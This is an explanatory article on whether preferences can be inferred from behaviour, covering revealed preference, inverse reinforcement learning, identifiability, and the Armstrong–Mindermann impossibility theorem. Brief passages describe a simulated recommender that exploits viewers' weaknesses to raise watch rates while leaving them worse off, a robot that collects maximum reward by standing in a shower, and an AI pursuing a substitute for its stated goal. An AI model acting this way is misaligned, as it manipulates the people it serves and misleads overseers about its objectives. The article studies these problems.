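# Can human preferences be inferred from behaviour? Impossibility results for irrational agents and the debate over the reward hypothesis

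## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what people want by watching what they do. Economists have used the idea to study consumers since the 1930s. Computer scientists took it up around 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning, because they wanted machines to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. Many proposals for making AI systems safe now rely on some version of it, in which the system observes people, infers what they value as a numerical "reward", and acts to increase that reward. These proposals assume that behaviour carries enough information to identify a person's goals and that a numerical reward can represent those goals. Researchers dispute both assumptions.

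Suppose Ana says each morning that she will eat fruit that evening, but each evening she eats cake, even though both are in the kitchen. A friend who shops for her has to decide which food she prefers. Ana may prefer cake, or she may prefer fruit and repeatedly fail to act on that preference.

Both accounts predict the same choices. If Ana prefers cake, she will eat cake. If she prefers fruit but gives in to whatever tempts her most at eight o'clock, she will also eat cake, and watching her for another month would not favour either account. Her morning promise does not settle the matter either, because it can be interpreted in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two ways of treating what people say they prefer, either as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind or as more behaviour. If the promise is just more behaviour,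 the cake account can explain it, since Ana may like to think of herself as a fruit eater at breakfast or may want to please whoever is listening. An observer who takes the promise as sincere is therefore assuming something about Ana that they did not learn by watching her.

### Ana's kitchen in numbers

The terms for stating this exactly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard definitions, all of which can be illustrated with the example of Ana's kitchen.

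A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given step, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. Suppose Ana is always rested the evening after she eats fruit and sluggish the evening after she eats cake. Rested and sluggish are the two states, and in each she can eat fruit or cake. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Ana's policy is to eat cake in both. An observer who knows an agent's policy knows all of its behaviour, including what it would do in states it has not yet reached. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer knows the policy, so anything the observer still cannot work out is not due to a lack of data.

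A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state. A higher reward means that the action serves the goal better, whether or not anybody enjoys it. Here are two possible reward functions for Ana.

- The cake reward gives 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, in either state.
- The wellbeing reward gives 3 for cake and 2 for fruit when she is rested, and 1 for cake and 0 for fruit when she is sluggish. Cake is always one point nicer, and being sluggish costs two points.

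Both are *Markov rewards*, meaning that they depend only on the current step. Yesterday's cake affects the wellbeing reward only through today's sluggishness, which is part of the state. A reward that counted Friday's cake only after four days of fruit would not be Markov unless the state included a record of the week. Rewards for real tasks often need such a record. Murphy gives the example of an agent that has to shear a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. A single moment of play may not show whether the agent has done it, and the researchers he cites scored a run of recent video frames instead.

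Ana has many evenings ahead of her, so the numbers have to be added up. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step it is delayed, and the *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along one course of events:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy calculates that with the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the present step counts. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the steps go on forever. When outcomes depend on chance, the expected return is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes.

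With γ at 0.9 and a rested first evening, eating fruit every night earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 under the wellbeing reward. Eating cake every night earns 3 on the first evening and 1 on each later evening, for a discounted total of 12. No policy beats fruit every night, because eating cake gains one point that evening but loses a discounted 1.8 the next. A policy with the highest expected return is an *optimal policy*. A policy's *regret* under a given reward function is how much less value it achieves than an optimal policy.

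| Reward function | Fruit every night | Cake every night | Regret of Ana's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake reward | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wellbeing reward | 20 | 12 | 8 |

So Ana is either behaving perfectly or losing eight points out of twenty. The two verdicts differ in how they connect what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this connection the *planner*, the map from an agent's reward function to its policy, which contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. If Ana has the cake reward and a far-sighted planner, which always yields an optimal policy, she eats cake in both states. If she has the wellbeing reward and a short-sighted planner, which picks whichever action scores higher tonight, she compares 3 with 2, or 1 with 0, and again eats cake in both states. Both pairs produce the same policy, which is all the observer sees.

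The difference matters when the friend shops for Ana. If the friend buys only cake and the wellbeing reward is the true one, Ana stays eight points below what she could have had. If the friend buys only fruit and Ana just loves cake, she loses all ten points.

Suppose Ana cares less than half as much about tomorrow as about tonight, so her discount factor γ is below 0.5. If this impatience is part of what she wants and not a lapse, tomorrow's two-point loss weighs less than tonight's one-point gain, and eating cake every night is optimal even under the wellbeing reward. Whether she is making a mistake therefore depends on whether her impatience counts as one of her goals or as an error.

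We could distinguish some of these explanations by offering Ana two extra slices tomorrow if she leaves tonight's alone. A far-sighted cake lover would wait, since two slices tomorrow at a discount factor of 0.9 are worth 1.8 tonight, while a short-sighted Ana would not. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if an agent's rationality is unknown, even many such tests may not show which explanation is right.

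### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists met a form of Ana's problem long before computer scientists did. Early theories of consumer choice explained purchases by utility, meaning the pleasure a good gives, but nobody could observe this pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson objected that once utility had been discredited as a psychological concept, it could explain behaviour only circularly. People were said to choose what had most utility for them, and the evidence that it had most utility was that they chose it. He suggested getting rid of the problem by starting again with choice itself and "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

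The result was the theory of revealed preference, in which a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if she has revealed a preference for one basket over another, she should not reveal the opposite on another occasion (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Ten years after proposing the axiom, Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that such a consistent pattern exists.

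Ana has chosen cake over fruit every evening, so on a strict reading she prefers cake and there is nothing more to ask. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, revealed preference theory originally aimed to move the study of consumers away from subjective mental states altogether. Most economists did not follow Samuelson that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ongoing dispute between behaviourists, who hold that preferences merely summarise patterns of choice, and mentalists, who hold that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so what a person chooses can differ from what they prefer.

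How we define preferences affects how we judge people's welfare. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains that Samuelson's purpose in 1938 was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Cheaper cake makes Ana better off if her choices define her preferences, but it may well not if she prefers fruit and fails to choose it. Asking which is true of Ana only makes sense if her preferences are separate from her choices, so that she can choose wrongly. Anyone who hopes to help her do better than she does now already assumes this.

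Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested that a machine could learn a skill from an expert by inferring the expert's reward, and that a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Both uses require recovering the hidden quantity behind choice, which Samuelson had wanted to do without. Ng and Russell's formulation assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal.

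Part of the appeal was practical. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives the example of driving. A good driver balances several things at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how to trade them off but easy to find someone who can demonstrate. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and recommendations based on that estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

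A machine can also learn from demonstrations by copying them, without inferring what the demonstrator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning a reward is often better, however, when the machine must outperform people, perform the task in new environments, or be interpretable.

The easier advantage to see is that a goal can be carried into a new situation. A machine that has copied Ana's policy can predict that she will eat cake when the choice is cake or fruit. The copied policy gives no prediction for a hotel breakfast buffet, while a reward function that covered taste and tiredness could at least rank the dishes. Economists use inferred preferences in the same way. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing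 tax and then simulated their behaviour under different taxes. The simulations indicated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

Outperforming the person observed matters most to alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue human goals more competently than humans can. A copy of Ana's policy earns 12 by the wellbeing reward, as she does, but a machine that had inferred that reward could help her reach 20. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this idea to define value alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive reward according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models on human preferences as similar in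 spirit.

To improve on Ana's own choices, a machine must assume that they fall short of what she wants. Yet IRL infers what she wants by assuming that her choices are close to the best she could make. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this assumption a big limitation and study one case in which it fails, when the person is still learning what they like. Someone new to films tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and a recommendation system that treats each early choice as a settled taste will misjudge them. Ana, too, may not yet have discovered how much better she feels after eating fruit.

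### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of reward and human goals often run together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

IRL rests on the claim that *behaviour reveals the reward*, meaning that with enough observation of what a person does, one can recover the reward function the person is acting on. Ana's case is a reason to doubt this claim, because it is hard to tell which of the two candidates above is her reward function. Her case does not cast doubt on whether she has one, and both candidates are valid reward functions.

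The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is a different claim. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. This could be false even if people's goals could be fully known. Suppose Ana explained herself completely and truthfully, and she cares about her health and her grandmother's recipes but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Her friend would then know all her goals but might still be unable to express them as one number per evening.

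The third claim is that *maximising a reward suffices for intelligence*. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which explains intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as means of maximising reward. The hypothesis concerns what reward can produce in an agent, and leaves open where the reward comes from and whether it matches anything a person wants. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so nobody had to infer it from a player's behaviour. Programs that trained on this reward by playing against themselves came to exceed every human player. Their success is some evidence about what reward can produce, but not about whether anyone could infer Ana's goals from how she spends her evenings.

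The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because Sutton contributed to both. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) state in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that they examine only the one about goals. They also point out that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy defined it, and if every goal amounts to maximising a reward. Even then, a machine that could maximise any reward would need someone to supply the right one, which in Ana's case means knowing whether to count the cake as a goal or a mistake.

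## How much does behaviour reveal if the person is assumed to be rational?

Ana's case is hard because she may be making a mistake. Inference should be easier with her flatmate Ben, who makes none. Fruit leaves Ben rested and cake leaves him sluggish, as they do Ana, but he eats fruit every evening. Suppose an observer knows Ben's policy, his discount factor of 0.9 and what each food does to him, and assumes that he always maximises expected return. The observer still cannot work out Ben's reward function, because many reward functions make eating fruit every evening optimal.

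### Rewards that fit the same choices

The most awkward of these is the zero reward, which Ng and Russell noticed when they first set out the problem. If Ben's reward is zero whatever he does, then every policy is optimal, including his. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more observation does not help, because the zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment. An algorithm also cannot reserve the answer "zero" for people who really are indifferent, since an indifferent person may happen to act exactly like someone with strong preferences.

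Suppose the observer learns that Ben finds cake one point nicer than fruit and dislikes being sluggish. Eating cake tonight gains him one point but loses him 0.9 times tomorrow's penalty for sluggishness, so fruit is optimal whenever that penalty is at least 1.11 points. Penalties of 2 and 2,000 both fit his choice of fruit. Ng and Russell's general result has the same form. A reward fits if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which require the chosen action to do at least as well as each alternative in every state, and a whole region of rewards satisfies them.

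Some of this ambiguity comes only from the scale used to measure reward. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no optimal policy in any environment. Four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore give the agent the same incentives as states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

*Potential shaping* changes more than the units. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and call it the state's potential. Then add a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to the discounted potential of the next state s′ minus the potential of the current one:

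new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and the terms far in the future shrink to nothing. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

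For Ben, start with the wellbeing reward and give the rested state a potential of 2 and the sluggish state a potential of 0.

| Situation | Wellbeing reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, eats fruit | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Rested, eats cake | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Sluggish, eats fruit | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sluggish, eats cake | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

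The new reward, which we can call the fruit reward, describes someone who likes fruit better than cake and does not care about being sluggish, whereas the wellbeing reward describes someone who prefers the taste of cake but gives it up to avoid being sluggish the next day. From a rested start, fruit every night earns 20 under the wellbeing reward and 18 under the fruit reward. Cake every night earns 12 and 10, so the regret of eating cake is 8 under both. As long as nothing in the kitchen changes, an assistant that confused the two rewards would do Ben no harm.

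### Choices that vary from night to night

Most people do not eat the same thing every evening. Suppose instead that Ben eats fruit on 69 per cent of evenings and cake on the others, whether he is rested or sluggish. The variation helps the observer, because how often he chooses fruit indicates how much better it is for him.

Economists have used this idea since the 1980s in a field called *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers preferences from sequences of choices among a few options, such as whether to replace a bus engine this month or keep it running. In these models Ben makes no mistakes. A passing mood adds a random amount to the appeal of each food, and he picks whichever comes out ahead. The observer cannot see the mood, so his choice looks random. If the moods follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, Ben chooses action a in state s with probability

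π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the *action value*, the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The number λ measures how much the moods matter, and the sum runs over all available actions b.

IRL researchers call this formula noisy rationality, and often derive it by assuming that the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions once their scales match, so observing Ben's behaviour can't show whether he has moods or likes variety, however long we watch.

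Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

λ log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

With λ at 1, Ben's choices give log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, so fruit is worth 0.8 points more to him than cake, counting later consequences. Under the wellbeing reward, he loses 1 in taste tonight and gains 1.8 from being rested tomorrow. Under the fruit reward, all 0.8 comes from taste tonight. The observer can infer the total but not how it divides between tonight and tomorrow.

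Rust pointed out this limit for economists' models in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left in them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtained the corresponding result for IRL. They show that the rewards that fit a noisily rational policy are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

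where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ and v assigns any number at all to each state. This v is the potential with its sign reversed. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Ben has four rewards, one for each food in each state, but his behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, the probability of fruit when rested and when sluggish. The observer is therefore one number short for each state.

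If v is zero everywhere and λ is 1, the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability, −0.37 for fruit and −1.17 for cake. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial method fits any observed behaviour perfectly. Cao and colleagues also take λ as known. If it is unknown, the observer cannot recover the scale of the reward either, since doubling λ and every reward together leaves the probabilities unchanged.

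To get a single answer, researchers restrict the rewards they consider. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. For the bus engines, that action is replacement, since the price of a new engine is known. If Ben's observer sets the reward for cake at 0 in both states, the only reward that fits gives 0.8 for fruit, which is the fruit reward with 1 subtracted throughout. Ng and Russell assumed instead that reward depends only on the state. That leaves a "rest reward" of about 0.89 for each rested evening and 0 for each sluggish one, apart from an added constant.

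These assumptions matter once Ben's circumstances change. Suppose he starts drinking coffee in the morning, and it leaves him rested no matter what he ate the night before.

| Reward | Fruit now | Fruit after Ben takes up coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing reward | 69% | 27% |
| Fruit reward | 69% | 69% |
| Rest reward | 69% | 50% |

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, meaning that it fixes the numbers without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and Ben's case supports them, because setting cake to 0 in both states assumes that cake is as good on a sluggish evening as on a rested one. If the wellbeing reward is the true one, the observer's prediction for the coffee drinker will be wrong by 42 percentage points.

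An anchor is more credible when there is an independent reason for it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that readers get nothing more from a story once they stop reading it. Some predictions need no anchor. If someone gave Ben an extra point for every piece of fruit and the foods kept their present effects, all three rewards would predict fruit on 86 per cent of evenings.

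### Watching the same person somewhere else

The observer can also wait until Ben takes up coffee and see what he eats then. Amin and Singh use such changes of environment to distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Ambiguity is *representational* when the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as with a change of units, and they regard this kind as harmless. It is *experimental* when observing behaviour in some other environment would distinguish the candidates.

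Whether potential shaping is harmless depends on how we write the reward. The fruit reward gives 1.8 for the fruit itself, whatever happens the next day, so its prediction differs from the wellbeing reward's once Ben drinks coffee. We could instead attach the bonus to waking up rested. Cake also gets the bonus when Ben drinks coffee, for a total of 3 + 1.8 − 2 = 2.8 against 1.8 for fruit. A perfectly rational Ben would then switch to cake, as he would under the wellbeing reward. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind, in which the bonus depends on the state actually reached, preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

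Amin and Singh illustrate experimental ambiguity with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that square y is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls resolves the ambiguity. In one new layout, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

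An observer who can design environments freely needs very few of them to estimate a rational agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first give the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until they have located the state's value. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. They admit that nobody could rearrange the world this freely, so they also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid where the best square was worth 10 points. The best single-maze method they tried still had an error of more than 5, and choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many rewards as possible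 worked much better.

For noisily rational agents, two environments are usually enough. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if the same reward governs behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, or often just where the discount factors differ. Ben with and without coffee meets this condition, but two kitchens in which the foods have the same effects would not. More generally, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment doesn't help when potential shaping turns the true reward into the same wrong reward in both environments, using a different potential in each. Even when the condition holds, environments that are nearly alike can magnify small errors in the estimated choice probabilities. The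 theorem also assumes that the person is rational in the same way in both environments, which we cannot assume about Ana.

The environment can also include other people. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a noisily rational follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. If the ranger always divides patrols in the same way, the poacher's choices reveal only how attractive each site is on average under that division. A poacher who often visits a heavily patrolled site may expect a large prize despite fearing capture, or may expect a modest prize and have no such fear. These two poachers would react differently to a new patrol plan. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no method can guarantee a nearly optimal plan from observations of one fixed pair of strategies, however long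 the observation lasts.

The proposed remedy is for the leader to vary its own strategy to learn how the follower responds. The loss from acting on the inferred reward then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many interactions. No method can improve much on that rate in the hardest games. The leader needs only an estimate of the follower's reward that is good enough to plan with, not the exact reward, but passive observation can fail to provide even that.

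### What consistent purchases establish

A change in prices slightly changes a shopper's environment, and economists have a precise account of what her choices can then reveal. Suppose fruit costs £1 and cake £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £5 on one fruit and two cakes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two fruit and one cake. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £4, so her choices reveal that she prefers each basket to the other. Someone who always wants more of both foods and spends in the best way could not make both choices.

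Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. Given a finite record of prices and purchases, some utility function that always rises with more of any good explains every purchase if and only if the record contains no such cycle, however long (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). The proof also shows how to construct a utility function that fits. Requiring utility to rise with more of any good excludes constant utility, which would explain any purchases, much as the zero reward explains any behaviour.

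If the data pass the test, an economist can conclude that the shopper acts as if she were maximising something, and can predict a range of purchases at new prices. Any rescaling of the utility function that keeps baskets in the same order fits equally well, so the data do not show how much more she likes one basket than another. In this respect the economist learns less than an observer who assumes that Ben is noisily rational. But the economist can find out that the assumption of rationality is false, whereas an observer who allows any reward for each action in each state can explain whatever Ben does in a single kitchen.

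### Beliefs that the observer cannot see

So far the observer has assumed that Ben knows what the foods do to him. If Ben wrongly believes that cake will make him ill, he may eat fruit every night even though he prefers cake and doesn't mind sluggishness. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which let them estimate how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

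In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent when the observer knows the agent's goal but not its model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer sees this utility in the data, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned. Each assumption makes the observer's task easier, but the agent may still have any internal model of cause and effect that agrees with what it has seen.

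In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. It is about to treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in five of the earlier patients had that blood pressure naturally. All of them recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0, which adds 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. The other three in five never had that blood pressure, so the observer cannot tell from the data what the AI expects the drug to do to them. It might expect treatment 0 to cure them all and treatment 1 to cure none, or the reverse. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's overall advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

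Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention of this kind. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in the old data, and watching the agent in several environments further narrows the range of possible decisions. But they also prove that if the agent learns that some part of the world has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision.

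They also relax the assumption that the observer knows the AI's goal. Suppose the AI is pursuing a substitute for recovery. If the observer knows only that recovery by the official measure nearly always counts as success by the AI's own measure, the range widens but is still somewhat informative. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, past behaviour places no limit on what the AI will prefer. Someone inferring Ben's goals is closer to this position, since they do not know his reward.

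### Useful without being unique

An inferred reward can still be useful when many others would fit the behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes for IRL. Whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones does not matter much for imitating the person, as long as they help with the imitation, but it is crucial for understanding what the person wants.

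The Google Maps study is closer to imitation. Its reward function, fitted to recorded trips, has 360 million parameters. The main difficulty was planning over the world's roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a method that uses a robust but computationally demanding model of noisy choice for the first part of a route and a faster route finder for the rest. Engineers can adjust where the switch happens.

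Choosing a route does not require a unique reward. Without discounting, potential shaping adds the same amount to every route between two given places (the destination's potential minus the starting point's), so the best route stays the best. The improvement in Google Maps' recommendations is good evidence that the inferred reward ranks routes usefully, but much weaker evidence about how much travellers mind hills or traffic, because a different set of 360 million numbers could have produced the same recommendations.

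## Why can behaviour not be split into goals and mistakes?

The observer could learn something about Ben's reward because they assumed they knew how he turns a reward into choices. Nobody knows this about Ana. Without that assumption, an observer has to infer both her reward function and her planner from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in that case, even complete knowledge of her behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to ten, the first could be any number, because the second can make up the difference.

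### The theorem and its proof

If R is a reward function, π a policy and p a planner, then p(R) = π means that someone with planner p who wanted R would follow π. The pair (p, R) is then called a *decomposition* of π. Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards range from −1 to 1, which only fixes the units. They assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so watching the person longer would teach the observer nothing new.

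Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it is given. It therefore returns π when given R, which is all the theorem requires. Someone with this planner acts from fixed habit and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

Excluding creatures of habit would not help the observer much. The condition p(R) = π constrains what the planner does with only one reward function, so Ana's planner could be perfectly rational for every reward function except her own. Her behaviour does exclude some planners, such as one that always chooses fruit. But according to the second half of the theorem, any planner that can produce her policy does so for some reward function.

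Here are three decompositions of Ana's policy of eating cake in both states. The last column gives her regret if she starts rested, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward function | Planner | Resulting picture of Ana | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake reward (1 for cake, 0 for fruit) | Far-sighted: picks a policy with the highest return | She loves cake and gets what she wants | 0 |
| Wellbeing reward | Short-sighted: picks the action with the higher reward tonight | She would be better off with fruit but gives in to taste | 8 |
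| Reversed cake reward (−1 for cake, 0 for fruit) | Contrary: picks a policy with the lowest return | She dislikes cake and defeats herself every evening | 10 |

In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised the contrary planner with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He asked whether anyone could distinguish a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from one who does exactly the worst thing according to the opposite preferences. Shah agreed that nobody could without further assumptions, and added that if we train a system end to end only to match human behaviour, we "basically just get nonsense".

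### Watching Ana in other kitchens

Watching Ben again after he took up coffee helped because the candidate rewards then predicted different choices. We can test Ana too, by offering her two extra slices tomorrow if she leaves tonight's alone. If she refuses, the first row of the table is wrong, but the cake reward is still possible, because a short-sighted cake lover would also refuse. If she waits, we can rule out the short-sighted planner, but the wellbeing reward is still possible if she plans ahead for cake and ignores how she will feel. Each test rules out some pairs of planner and reward, but every reward still fits her behaviour when paired with a different planner.

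The theorem shows that this holds for any series of tests. All the environments in which Ana could be placed can be treated as one large environment whose state records which kitchen she is in. Her behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, and the theorem covers every policy. The pairs that fit this policy predict the same choices in every environment but differ on what would be good for her, so her choices cannot show which pair is correct.

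The more hopeful results of Amin and Singh and of Cao and colleagues rely on a fixed planner, so each new choice narrows down the possible rewards. If the planner can also vary, a new choice narrows down only the possible combinations of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity to the two kinds Amin and Singh described, representational and experimental. They consider it worse because observing the agent in more environments may not remove it.

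### What a helper can lose

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a recommendation system that offers each viewer one of 1,000 videos a day. Five numbers describe what a viewer likes, such as genre and storyline, and five describe which tricks work on them, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the viewer watches a video to the end is

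exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the viewer's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from their weaknesses. Swapping the two sets of numbers leaves this probability unchanged, so viewing records alone could never show which five are the preferences.

The difference matters a lot to viewers. A system that has all ten numbers and picks videos to get them watched succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, but leaves viewers at about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. A system that picks the video each viewer would most enjoy succeeds only 46 per cent of the time, but leaves them at about +3. These figures depend on the simulation's assumption that tricks have no value for the viewer, which the viewing records could not establish.

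A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how far Ana's friend can hedge by looking for a shopping policy that does tolerably well whatever Ana wants. The theorem concerns agents whose reward readings may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. If any reading could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot tell whether showering is worthless and baking cakes is good, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to cases like the friend's, where the evidence is Ana's possibly mistaken behaviour instead of reward readings.

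In symbols, regret is Reg(π, R) = V_R* − V_R^π, where V_R^π is the expected return of the helper's policy π under the reward R and V_R* is the highest that any policy achieves. For every policy π,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_π′,R Reg(π′, R)

The left side is the largest regret that the helper's policy could have under any reward function. The right side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Both sides range over all reward functions because Ana's behaviour has ruled none out.

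Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each reward R with its negative, −R, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R. Its regret under R is the best possible return minus V, and its regret under −R is V minus the worst possible return under R. For any policy, these regrets add up to the best return minus the worst, so at least one of them must be at least half of that difference. Choosing the R that makes this difference largest gives the bound.

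Suppose the friend decides what Ana eats each evening, and that she either gets 1 for cake and −1 for fruit or the reverse.

| Friend's policy | Regret if Ana wants cake | Regret if Ana wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Cake every night | 0 | 20 |
| Fruit every night | 20 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each night | 10 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 20, so the friend cannot get the larger number below 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value under either candidate reward. With more candidates, hedging can lose more than half. If Ana gets 1 for fruit on a rested evening and −1 for anything else, fruit every night earns 10 and the coin toss earns −4.5, a regret of 14.5.

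The bound describes the worst case but doesn't show how likely that case is. A friend who is sure that Ana does not secretly hate cake can ignore the reversed reward. But it is hard to explain how the friend could have become sure.

### Probabilities need a prior over planners

An observer who reasons with probabilities would start with a prior probability for each reward and update it by the likelihood of Ana's behaviour if that reward were hers. Armstrong and Mindermann write this likelihood as

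P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

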